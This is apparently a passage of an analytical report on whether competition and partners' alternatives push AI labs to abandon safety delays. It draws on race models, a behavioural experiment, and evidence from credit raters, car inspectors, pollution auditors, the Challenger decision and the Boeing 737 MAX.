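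Under a common rule, all the labs arrive together, so no lab loses the prize by waiting. They would then accept a month of delay for a reduction of only 0.25 percent.

| Scenario | Computing power used for research on stronger models | Length of the period (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 | 81% |
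| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

The common rule maximises the labs' joint profit and leaves out gains and losses to everyone else. It almost stops research on stronger models, but the labs still reach the end of the period, mainly because their computing power keeps growing.

All of these figures depend on assumed scenarios. The 18 months and the 75 percent are the AI Futures Project's judgments, taken from a worked example. Gan also assumes that racing labs put half of their computing power into research, and sets the strength of the contest to produce that share. Gan therefore takes the 18 months as an input and calculates only the 69 months.

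If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the common rule lowers it to about 4 percent, and the gap between racing and the rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. If the chance at full speed is below about 12 percent, the model can't reproduce the assumed race, because the danger is too small to hold the labs back and they would go faster than assumed even without a prize for arriving first. The table is therefore of little use to someone who thinks the danger is that low.

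### Going from two developers to three

If two labs are racing and the partner of one joins as a third developer, the chance of catastrophe in the table rises from 53 to 75 percent. The hazard reduction a lab requires to delay by a month also rises, from 5.0 to 8.3 percent. A lab that could cut the hazard by 6 percent by waiting another month would therefore wait if it had one rival, but not if it had two.

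This probably overstates what a typical partner would do. Gan gives every developer equal ability and its own computing power, while a partner often starts well behind, as Microsoft did with its own models. The model also divides a fixed total hazard among the labs. If each lab adds a fixed amount of hazard instead, the pressure from the prize peaks at three labs and then falls, so labs may slow down as more join. Total risk still rose with each added lab in Gan's calculations, which went up to five labs.

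To examine what one lab can achieve by slowing down alone, Gan holds one of three labs to a lower research share and lets the other two adjust.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe if one lab slows | Chance if all three slow | Part of the common rule's gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
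| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

A lab that nearly stops its research lowers the risk by 18 percentage points, from 75 percent to 57 percent. That is a large reduction for one company, but only about a quarter of what the rule would achieve.

Gan doesn't repeat this exercise for other numbers of labs, but the published figures allow a rough estimate if the other developers keep their speed. When one of two labs cuts its research to 0.06 percent, the risk falls from 53 to about 33 percent. With three labs it falls from 75 to 61 percent, and with four from 81 to 72 percent. The reduction from one lab's slowdown shrinks from about 20 percentage points to 14 and then 9, because with each extra developer the lab controls a smaller part of the hazard, and the others are also moving faster.

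Rivals may change speed when one lab slows down, and their response depends on how many labs are racing. When the race is nearly even, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down too if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each lab will be worth without it, where *N* is the number of labs. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. The threshold is 0 with two labs, 3 with three and 8 with four, and Gan sets the prize at exactly 3 times a lab's worth without it. A single rival would therefore slow down a little, and two rivals would hardly react. Three rivals would want to speed up, but in this scenario they are already at maximum speed.

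By the same rough method, leaving the partner out of a rule would raise the risk from 6 percent to about 39 percent. This assumes that two labs cut their research to 0.06 percent while a partner of equal ability continues at 50 percent.

### When two developers can hold back

In Gan's model, each lab chooses one research share for the whole period, so it can't slow down on condition that the others do. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and watch each other. Safety improves at a fixed rate *g*, where 1 is the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the level that safety research has reached. Beyond it, the firms risk a disaster that would permanently end both their profits.

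Each firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and falls at rate *β* with its rival's. The firms' choices depend on the *effective hazard*, a single number for how dangerous it is to race from the safe level. If this hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms can't sustain a safe pace. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, they can, and a race in which both always go at full speed isn't stable. Between the two values, either outcome is possible.

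With *g* = 0.5, *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.3, each firm would race whatever the other did, because the extra growth is worth more than the danger. At 1.2, a leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. High risk favors slowing down because both firms bear it. A firm that pauses at the safe level can expect its rival not to go far beyond that level, since the rival would be risking its own profits.

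At 0.9, both firms would prefer a safe pace, but neither can achieve it just by slowing down. In one example from Fudenberg and Koh, a leader that slows until its rival catches up earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if the rival always races. Racing from the start would earn it 0.3448, so slowing down lowers its earnings by about 1.5 percent. A public promise might help most in this middle range because it could change what each firm expects the other to do, even though it wouldn't change what either wants.

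Restraint can work even if a partner that is behind keeps racing at first. In the version Fudenberg and Koh analyse, the leader holds back while the firm behind catches up, and then both keep to the safe pace. The lab will give up its lead in this way only if safety research isn't too far behind. Whether the partner would then stop racing depends on how much it could lose in an accident. An accident that ruined only the AI business would hurt a diversified cloud company less than a specialised lab, but one that damaged the whole economy might hurt it more.

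A third developer need not make restraint impossible either. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can each stop developing but never restart. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain level of technology. The argument extends to more firms. The last one still developing would rather stop at that level, so the one before it can stop safely, and so on back to the first. Compared with Gan's result, this makes the number of developers less important and how well they can see each other more important.

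Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion, that even an enormous risk does not deter players from deploying. In this model the winner takes nearly everything, and a player that waits expects its rival to deploy anyway. Each player therefore expects the same harm from a catastrophe whether it waits or not, so the risk does not affect its decision.

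The two results conflict because they rest on different assumptions about what waiting achieves. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, one firm's restraint can lead the other to hold back, which lowers the chance of disaster. A lab whose partner will finish the same AI model on the original schedule is in the position that Tan describes. Waiting costs it money and prevents little, so even a lab that cares a great deal about safety could decide that delay is pointless. The lab would have a much better reason to wait if its partner would also stop.

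### A project the lab can't see

Companies often use their best models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh add this to their model by letting each firm see its rival's progress only after a fixed lag. If the lag is 12 months and safety advances at half of full speed, a firm that secretly races builds a lead worth six months of full-speed work before its rival can see it. The rival can then race too, but it can't erase the lead.

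If the hazard is low, the firms race whatever the lag. If it is high enough, they can keep to the safe pace even with a long lag, because a firm that raced in secret would endanger itself. At hazards in between, they can do so only if the lag is short.

A partner's unannounced in-house project is plausibly a case of this kind. In the bargaining examples, a replacement could not shorten the lab's delay if the lab didn't know about it. But in a race, a secret project can still do harm because the partner moves ahead while the lab waits as promised. A lab that suspects such a project also has less reason to start waiting.

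Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms learn of each other's progress equally late, but a partner may learn of the lab's progress much sooner. It may run the lab's data centres or have early access to its models. It may also place engineers inside the lab, as Microsoft's 2023 agreement with OpenAI allowed. The lab usually has no comparable access to the partner's research, so the partner could cheat on a mutual slowdown more easily than the lab could.

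Faster detection doesn't always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm may fear that its rival will keep going whatever happens. If the firm trusts its rival moderately, faster detection can tempt it to keep going until it sees the rival stop, and if both firms do this, neither stops. Once detection is fast enough, stopping first becomes worthwhile again. A partner that can observe the lab closely could be similarly tempted to let the lab stop first.

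### How people behave when they fall behind

In these models, firms calculate correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps. Unsafe also earned the player more immediately, whatever the other player chose. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. The player in front at the end won a prize of 100 units.

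Unsafe choices increased the risk that a player who won or tied would lose all their earnings to a setback. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Contrary to the researchers' predictions, people did not choose Safe more often at 90 percent than at 60, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. In their fullest analysis, a player who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if the opponent's last choice was Unsafe. If both had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks.

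The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. The effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and was no longer significant when the researchers excluded each player's first choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those in front were, if anything, more likely to choose it again. The evidence that players copy their opponents is stronger, although the effect narrowly missed significance in the type of analysis the researchers had planned in advance (p = 0.057).

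The experiment also leaves out the main reason for restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Players couldn't pause either, since choosing Safe still moved them forward. The experiment gives modest support to the idea that a lab's managers would find it harder to keep waiting once they saw their partner hurrying. It can't show how much harder, or whether directors with a legal duty to a mission would behave like people playing for small sums online.

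### When the partner shares the lab's findings or profits

A partner may hold a licence to everything the lab discovers. In the nearest case in Gan's model, all labs immediately publish their findings on AI capabilities. No lab can then get ahead, so moving faster no longer helps a lab win the prize. Each lab's research also advances all the others, so each lab takes account of all the danger its research adds. The labs slow to the pace they would keep under the common rule, without anyone ordering them to.

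A full licence should somewhat reduce a lab's incentive to race its partner, because the lab gains little by racing a company that will receive its results anyway. But a licence usually works in one direction, so the partner can keep its own discoveries private. Gan notes that private research and late publication both bring back the incentive to hurry. Rival labs outside the licence also still give both companies a reason to hurry.

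Shared findings create another problem for a lab that wants to stop completely. In Gan's model, sharing determines how much research the labs do on average, but not which of them does it. With two equal developers, each would use 0.06 percent of its computing power for research. If one stopped, the other would want to restore the average, and could do so by going to 0.12 percent. A licence can therefore slow both companies while also preventing either one from reducing average research further by pausing.

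The partner becomes an additional competitor only if it can continue alone. A licensee has to wait when the lab waits if it has no research team or if its contract keeps it from training a much stronger model, as Microsoft's did until October 2025.

Owning part of the lab also gives a partner less reason to race. Tan proposes sharing the prize as one way to stop players from deploying too early, and a shareholding does this to some extent. Suppose a partner owns 27 percent of the lab, as Microsoft did of OpenAI, and competes on equal terms with that lab and one other. Half of any increase in the partner's chance of winning then comes at the expense of the lab it partly owns, which reduces its net gain by about one seventh. The partner also has more to lose in a catastrophe. In Gan's formula, the two effects together would reduce the incentive the prize gives the partner to hurry by about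 a third. The partner would still have a much stronger reason to hurry than it would under a common rule.

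## Evidence from rating agencies, inspectors and auditors

Few frontier AI labs exist, and outsiders rarely see how a lab chooses how long to wait, so it is hard to measure whether a partner's alternatives affect that decision. Other industries have thousands of suppliers whose job is to be strict with their customers. A rating agency judges how likely a company is to repay its debts, a garage tests whether a car's exhaust is clean enough, and an auditor measures a factory's pollution. The customer usually chooses and pays the supplier, and may be able to find a more lenient one. Researchers can compare the supplier's verdict with later events or a second measurement to help tell when standards have slipped.

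### A third rating agency

Companies that issue bonds pay rating agencies to grade the bonds on a scale from AAA down to D. Investors see the grades for free, and many are allowed to hold only bonds above a cut-off called investment grade, so a high grade lets a company borrow more cheaply. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated this business until a smaller agency, Fitch, expanded through mergers. In the median industry, Fitch issued less than a tenth of bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007.

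Fitch's market share grew much faster in some industries than in others. Its average share in construction rose from 8 percent in 1995–2000 to 28 percent in 2001–2006, while in air, water and road transport it rose only from 12 to 15 percent. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses these differences to test whether the two older agencies became more lenient where they faced more competition.

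Their ratings did rise. When Fitch's share of an industry went up by 14 percentage points (one standard deviation), about one company in five moved up a step, for example from A− to A. When Becker and Milbourn followed the same companies over time and adjusted for their finances, the figure was one in nine. The ratings also became less informative. Companies that S&P rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade where Fitch had a 13 percent share, but 2.2 times as likely where Fitch had 31 percent. Fewer than 200 companies in the data defaulted, so these ratios are imprecise.

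The companies could not escape the older agencies. Moody's and S&P rated nearly every public corporate bond in the United States, whether or not the issuer paid. A disappointed company could withhold its fee and hire Fitch, but the bad rating would still appear. Becker and Milbourn therefore favour an explanation based on reputation, in which an agency stays strict to protect its future profits and has less to protect once a competitor is going to take some of them.

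For a lab, this would reduce what it loses by breaking its promise, whereas a partner's outside option increases what it loses by keeping the promise. Either change could make a lab give way, but the claim is only about the second. However, Becker and Milbourn found a larger effect for companies with a lot of debt, which gain most from a good rating. This suggests that customers' wishes mattered too.

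The main weakness of the study is that Fitch did not expand into industries at random. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined the result using the same measure of competition and disputed that competition was the cause. They controlled for other possible links between Fitch's share and the ratings. For instance, if an industry's prospects improved in a way that company accounts don't record, its ratings would rise and Fitch might also find it easier to win business there, even if no agency had relaxed its standards.

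Becker and Milbourn had tried to rule this out. They found that Fitch's growth was unrelated to an industry's profits or its demand for debt. When they predicted Fitch's later share from its 1995 share alone, the effect on ratings was even larger, though they warned against relying on its size. Their main comparisons accounted for permanent differences between industries and changes that affected all industries at once, but could not account for a change specific to one industry. The result for indebted companies is harder to explain away, because it compares companies within the same industry and year. Better prospects also wouldn't explain why ratings became worse at predicting defaults.

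Other studies of ratings also have mixed results. Research summarised by HKUST (2023), a university in Hong Kong, found that ratings were stricter where the global agencies had more market power. After American regulators recognised a Japanese competitor, S&P's ratings of Japanese companies rose relative to its ratings elsewhere. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examines government ratings from 2000 to 2016 and finds that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after another competitor, DBRS, did.

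Becker and Milbourn also cite two cases in which competition improved quality. Ratings of insurers became more informative when a second agency entered that market, and competition had positive effects among analysts who recommend shares to investors. Those investors pay for the recommendations indirectly and want them to be accurate. We should expect an alternative supplier to weaken standards only if the customer wants them weaker.

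### Garages two blocks apart

A driver whose car fails an emissions test usually wants a pass and can have the car retested at another garage the same day. New York State licenses private garages to do the tests. It fixes the fee at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete on price. Most also do repairs, which bring in far more money than tests. An owner whose car fails is 11 percent less likely to return to that garage the following year.

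A mechanic can help a car pass by erasing the fault codes in its computer just before the test. The state tries to prevent this. In 2010 it audited every garage at least once and revoked 66 licences. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. They counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, and adjusted for the location, make, model, age and mileage of the cars.

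Overall, 93 percent of cars passed. Each extra rival raised the pass rate by 0.09 percentage points, which means that about one in 80 of the cars that would have failed now passed. The effect differed between groups:

| Tests | Change in pass rate per extra rival (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All | 0.09 |
| Cars built 1996–2000 | 0.25 |
| Cars built 2001 or later | 0.00 |
| Luxury cars | −0.06, not statistically significant |
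| All other cars | 0.11 |
| Garages in their first year of testing | 0.29 |
| Established garages | 0.07 |
| Garages that serve only their own fleet | −0.82 |

Competition raised pass rates only for cars built before 2001, which is the best evidence that mechanics were cheating. Erasing a car's fault codes also resets its computer's self-checks, which take some driving to complete. The rules let cars built before 2001 take the test with two checks incomplete, but newer cars with only one, so the trick works better on older cars. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts* reports another sign of cheating. When a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

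Extra rivals did not make garages more lenient towards owners of luxury cars. These owners are less likely than others to change garages when there are rivals nearby, perhaps because their time is worth more to them, and a garage has less reason to please a customer who will probably come back anyway.

Fleet garages test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, so they have no customers to lose. Rivals did not raise pass rates at these garages, which Bennett and colleagues count as support for their explanation. But pass rates there fell by 0.82 points for each nearby garage, and the effect should have been about zero if nearby garages were irrelevant to fleets. Something else about areas with many garages must affect fleet results, and it could affect ordinary garages too. This is a reason for caution about an average effect as small as 0.09 points.

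### From one inspector to two

Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, suggest that the effect in New York was small because drivers there already had many garages to choose from. On their account, competition had already done most of its damage to standards, so one more rival changed little. Measuring the effect of a first competitor requires places that start with only one inspector.

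Barahona and colleagues studied car inspections in Chile, where the government decides how many inspection firms may operate in each local market. About half of the more than 50 markets in the study had only one firm. The government added firms in 13 markets. Using over 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old, the researchers compared results for the same cars and the same firms before and after a competitor arrived.

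When a new competitor entered, the share of cars that passed at the existing firm rose by nearly 10 percentage points, counting both safety and emissions. For emissions alone, the pass rate rose from 90 percent to about 95 percent, so the share of cars that failed fell by about half. The effect was strongest where the existing firm had no competitors before, and further competitors added little. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which already had several competitors, they found almost no effect there either.

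Air pollution rose by about 20 percent in the markets that a new competitor entered, which is a lot given that only about one older car in twenty went from failing to passing inspection. Either those cars polluted heavily or something else also raised pollution.

Pass rates began to rise at least two quarters before the new competitor opened. Firms knew about a year ahead that it was coming, and Barahona and colleagues suggest that they were already building a reputation for easy passes. This is close to the fourth link of the claim, in which the lab foresees what its partner could do and acts in advance. But crowding could also explain the early rise. The government added competitors mainly because the number of cars was growing, and crowded stations may have been rushing their inspections. However, pass rates rose further after the new station opened, when crowding should have eased.

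### Auditors whom the plants could not choose

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat comes closer to a direct test than the evidence from New York, Chile and the bond market, where nobody assigned competitors at random. It took away some factories' choice of auditor and left others free to choose. Since 1996, the state has required its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. The rules looked strict, because the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports and no audit firm could serve the same factory for more than three years in a row.

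Plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about $800, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) had independent engineers measure the same pollutants at the same points soon after the auditors' visits. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, while the engineers found that 59 percent did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit.

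Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to randomly assign about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions to a new audit system for two years. These plants had to accept a randomly chosen auditor, who received a fixed fee of about $900 from a central pool. They therefore could not dismiss an auditor or withhold payment over bad news. Engineers rechecked a random fifth of the auditors' readings. In the second year, more accurate auditors also earned more.

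Under the old system, 29 percent of readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut this by 80 percent, to about 5 percent. About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants still under the old one. The reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk from an honest report because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. Part of the difference in pollution also comes from a few very high readings in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues cap the most extreme values, the difference shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

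This is the strongest evidence that a customer's power over its supplier can corrupt standards. Plants were assigned to the new system at random, so an improving industry or a growing number of cars can't explain the result. The engineers' measurements also show that the auditors' reports were false, whereas in New York cheating has to be inferred from pass rates. Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and fifteen did in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit under the new system, so the improvement did not come just from more honest firms joining it.

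The experiment can't show how much of this came from taking away the plants' choice of auditor. Every plant in the new system got the random assignment, the central payment, the higher fee and the rechecks together, and the bonus for accuracy was added in the second year. A sceptic could argue that the rechecks caused most of the change, and that auditors would have become honest even if plants had kept the right to dismiss them.

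Duflo and colleagues think that the parts depended on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, those with a reputation for leniency would still win business, even with rechecks. Without rechecks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and also take a bribe from the plant. They have some separate evidence on the bonus, because the pollution that auditors reported rose by 0.26 standard deviations when it began, although this estimate comes from comparing trends over time and not from random assignment. They have no similar evidence on taking away plants' choice of auditor, which is the part most relevant to a lab and its partner.

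### From inspectors to AI labs

None of these studies covers AI labs, so applying their findings to labs is an inference. Labs differ from inspectors in that a lab that slows down restrains itself rather than other people. When a garage passes a car that should fail its emissions test, the pollution harms other people and the garage loses nothing unless the state catches it. A lab that cuts its safety tests short could cause an accident that ruins its own business, so it has a reason to be strict that the garage lacks. But it also has more to gain from being lax, because it can sell its own new model sooner.

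It is also harder to tell when a lab's standards have slipped. An engineer can measure the smoke from a chimney again, but no measurement shows how long a lab should wait. If a lab shortens a delay from six months to three, it may have given in to its partner, or its tests may have shown that the model was safe. Outsiders can't easily tell which, and the lab's managers may persuade themselves that the tests justified the change.

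A lab's partner may want leniency less than a driver who wants a failing car to pass inspection or a polluting plant's owner who wants a clean report. If the partner builds the lab's model into its own products, it could face lawsuits and lose customers after an accident, so it might prefer to wait. It could even use its alternatives to demand more testing, just as investors who want accurate research can turn to a better analyst. But even a partner that fears an accident could press for an earlier release, because a delay costs it money at once, while the accident might never happen or might involve a competitor's product instead.

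A driver who can reach another garage in a minute can switch easily, whereas hiring away a leading lab's team or building a frontier model costs a partner billions. The result for luxury cars suggests that even a modest reluctance to switch can remove the effect. A cloud company that already sells two labs' models is much more like the ordinary driver, because it can direct customers from one to the other at little cost. The evidence from inspectors is therefore more relevant to partners that buy from a second lab than to those that hire the first lab's staff or build their own model.

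But a garage that fails a car risks losing only one customer among many. A lab may depend on a single partner for much of its revenue or computing power, so it could feel strong pressure even if the partner is unlikely to leave. The tiny effect in New York therefore does not show that the effect on a lab would be tiny. Nobody could assign partners to labs by lottery as Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors, though a contract might restrict a partner's choice in other ways.

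In Chile, the first competitor caused most of the decline in inspectors' standards. If AI is similar, a partner's first good substitute for a lab's model would weaken the lab's standards much more than its third. Most of the large partners already have more than one source of models, so a study of what happens when they add another might find almost no effect, as in New York, even if labs were already under strong pressure. A better test would compare a lab's safety decisions before and after its partner first gained a real alternative. The comparison would have to start well before that date, because the Chilean inspectors relaxed their standards months before their customers had an alternative.

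## Two engineering decisions made under the threat of a second supplier

Official inquiries can reveal more about what managers are thinking when they give way to a customer than counts of car inspections and bond ratings can, because investigators question the managers and read their messages. Two American inquiries looked at suppliers that gave up a slower option while a major customer had, or was seeking, another supplier. In January 1986 managers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster motors for the space shuttle, overrode engineers who wanted to wait for warmer weather. In 2011 Boeing dropped the idea of a new airliner after American Airlines turned to Airbus.

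### NASA's search for a second motor maker

Thiokol had been the only maker of the shuttle's booster motors since 1973. NASA drew up plans for a second source in 1974 and again in 1978, according to *Space Shuttle* (1986), a review by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office. NASA dropped the first plan when the shuttle fell behind schedule and the second for lack of money. Rival manufacturers revived the idea in early 1984 by promising to save NASA millions of dollars. NASA found no clear sign of such savings, but went ahead to strengthen national security and widen the industrial base. On 21 January 1986, a week before Challenger's last launch, it sent its terms to four interested companies.

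The terms were fairly favorable to Thiokol. NASA was negotiating its third purchase, of 120 to 180 motors, with Thiokol alone. A newcomer could compete only for part of the fourth, because NASA had reserved at least half of it for Thiokol. The newcomer would be guaranteed an order of just 40 motors and would have to pay for its own qualification tests, which the four companies expected to cost between $52 million and $101 million. The companies told GAO they had serious concerns about competing on these terms.

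Talks on the third purchase had begun two weeks before the flight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA, Thiokol in Contract Talks at Time of Blast* (1986). Analysts estimated that Thiokol took in $300 million to $400 million a year from NASA. Russell Bardos, a NASA manager, said the company was "not pleased" about the search for a second source. NASA did not yet have a second supplier, but Bardos said the search had already helped lower Thiokol's asking price.

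Thiokol's spokesman disputed that the talks had influenced the launch decision. He said a competitor would need at least five years to start taking business away: "If the (shuttle) program is going on, we're going to have the contract." He had reason to exaggerate, and NASA's timetable was shorter, with the competitor delivering its first motors when the third purchase ended, in 1988 or 1989. But even on that timetable, NASA could not have replaced Thiokol for two or three years.

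### The night before the launch

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of each motor, and hot gas had damaged them on earlier flights. On 27 January the forecast for launch time the next morning was about 26°F (−3°C). Thiokol's engineers feared that cold rings would seal too slowly. On a conference call that evening Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F (12°C), the lowest ring temperature on any previous flight.

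Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the motors, objected. George Hardy said the recommendation appalled him. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, later testified that he might have said such a limit could delay the launch until April. But Hardy also said he would not launch against Thiokol's advice, so Thiokol could have stopped the launch by sticking to its recommendation.

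Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided that Thiokol would recommend launching. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

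The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed itself at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer". This is the strongest official support for the view that commercial pressure influenced the decision. But the finding does not mention the threat of a second supplier, and a company that earns hundreds of millions of dollars a year from one buyer has reason to please it even if the buyer has no other supplier.

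Nobody mentioned the contract talks in the testimony that the Commission quoted about that night. Lund said that Marshall had always made Thiokol prove its motors were ready, whereas that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Mason said that Marshall's remarks had made little difference to him. Boisjoly felt that management was under great pressure to launch, which he attributed to what the Marshall managers said on the call. Managers who had weighed a contract against seven lives would hardly volunteer it, so their silence doesn't show that the contract played no part, but it does mean that the link to the second source rests on timing. A teaching case from the Online Ethics Center nevertheless states as fact that Thiokol's management feared losing its place as sole contractor.

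### What the House committee added

The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) put more weight on engineering. The committee blamed years of poor technical decisions by senior people at NASA and its contractors, who knew about the damaged seals and kept flying. On the launch decision, it found that Marshall's first response led Thiokol's managers to discount a proper technical concern. None of its eleven findings on that decision mentions a second source.

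The committee did find that Thiokol's existing contract gave it a financial reason to avoid delay. The company stood to earn an incentive fee of about $75 million if it kept costs down, while the penalty for a motor failure that destroyed a mission was $10 million. NASA had never penalised Thiokol for damage to the seals, which had happened more than 25 times. In 1985 Thompson had proposed a short-term fix that he thought would probably have delayed deliveries by a month or two. The committee suggested that the contract might partly explain why the company dismissed his plan. If so, months before the launch, Thiokol rejected a slower, safer course partly for money, and it would have had the same reason to do so without a rival.

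NASA's interest in other manufacturers may even have helped the engineers. In July 1985 Boisjoly used it to argue for more work on safety, warning colleagues that the seal problem looked so bad to NASA that the agency had asked Thiokol's competitors about their joints. After the accident, GAO similarly argued that a sole supplier may have too little incentive to correct safety problems, because its customer cannot credibly threaten to leave. Marshall's inspectors had found 23 breaches of contract in Thiokol's quality controls in 1984 and 33 in 1985. NASA might have had better motors if a second supplier had been in place by 1980.

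### Vaughan's contrary account

After years studying the records of the case, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that managers had followed the normal rules of their workplace, and that those rules led to disaster. She rejected the idea that they had knowingly traded safety for money. When a ring came back damaged, engineers studied it, found reasons to think the damage tolerable, and recorded it as an acceptable risk. They then judged the next, slightly worse case against the new standard. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident had described the same drift, from failing to recognise the joint problem to accepting it as a flight risk.

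In Vaughan's account, Thiokol's engineers lost the argument because their case was weak by the standards everyone on the call normally used, which required numbers. The coldest launch had left the most soot behind the first ring, but a launch at 75°F had left some too, and Boisjoly admitted that he could not quantify his concern. Managers could reject such a case without thinking about contracts. Vaughan thought NASA's schedule still mattered, but that it had shaped people's habits over the years, so nobody had to weigh it consciously that night.

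A purely commercial explanation also fits poorly with Thiokol's interests. If its managers had believed the engineers, launching would have been a bad way to protect the contract, because an accident would help their rivals. Within weeks a congressman said the crash would make it "much easier" to promote competition, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Morton Thiokol Faces Stiff Competition* (1986). A wish to please NASA could have tipped the decision only if the managers already thought the danger was small, and Vaughan explains why they did.

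Her account fits less well with those of Lund and Boisjoly, who both said that the usual burden of proof was reversed on the call. If they are right, Marshall departed from normal practice, and Thiokol's dependence on a customer would help explain why it went along. Thiokol probably approved the launch both because habit made the risk look acceptable and because it deferred to NASA. The second source may have made Thiokol a little more deferential, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

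Later events showed how weak NASA's alternative was. Thiokol redesigned the motors and resumed production, as GAO later reported. In 1989 NASA chose Lockheed to build a motor to replace Thiokol's, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lockheed Picked to Build New Space Shuttle Rocket Boosters*. Congress cancelled that project in 1993, and no shuttle ever flew on another company's booster motors.

### Boeing's new airliner and American's order

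American Airlines had a much better alternative in 2011. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its single-aisle airliner with more efficient engines. Boeing's competing 737 dated from the 1960s, and Boeing was leaning towards replacing it with an entirely new aircraft, which would have taken most of a decade. American had bought exclusively from Boeing for more than ten years. The New York Times reported in 2019 that in the spring of 2011 American's chief executive, Gerard Arpey, phoned Boeing's chief executive, James McNerney, to say American was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus.

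Boeing changed course within months. In July American announced an order for 260 aircraft from Airbus and 200 from Boeing. Half of the Boeing aircraft were to be 737s with new engines, a model that Boeing's board had not yet approved. The board approved it in August, and Boeing named it the 737 MAX.

American may only have hastened Boeing's decision. Boeing had already been studying new engines for the 737, and other airlines had ordered hundreds of A320neos at the Paris air show in June. Pressure from American is hard to separate from pressure from Airbus, because American's alternative was to buy Airbus's plane.

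Boeing's slower plan was also not a safety measure. The company wanted a new aircraft because it expected to sell a better one. A new design would not necessarily have been safer, since regulators grounded Boeing's newest airliner, the 787, in January 2013 after its batteries caught fire. The case shows Boeing abandoning a slow commercial plan because a customer had an alternative, and such a plan is easier to abandon than a public promise about safety.

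### From the quick design to the crashes

The 737 MAX had larger engines that sat further forward and tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, false sensor readings caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

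In its September 2020 report on the aircraft, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that competition with the A320neo had put great financial pressure on the programme to hold down costs and keep to its schedule. Boeing cut 2,000 hours of avionics testing, 3,000 hours of support for flight tests and 8,000 hours of work in an engineering simulator. American's order helps explain this pressure, since Boeing had chosen the re-engined 737 largely because it could deliver that aircraft sooner. The order also helps explain why the aircraft needed MCAS, because a new airframe could have accommodated large engines from the start.

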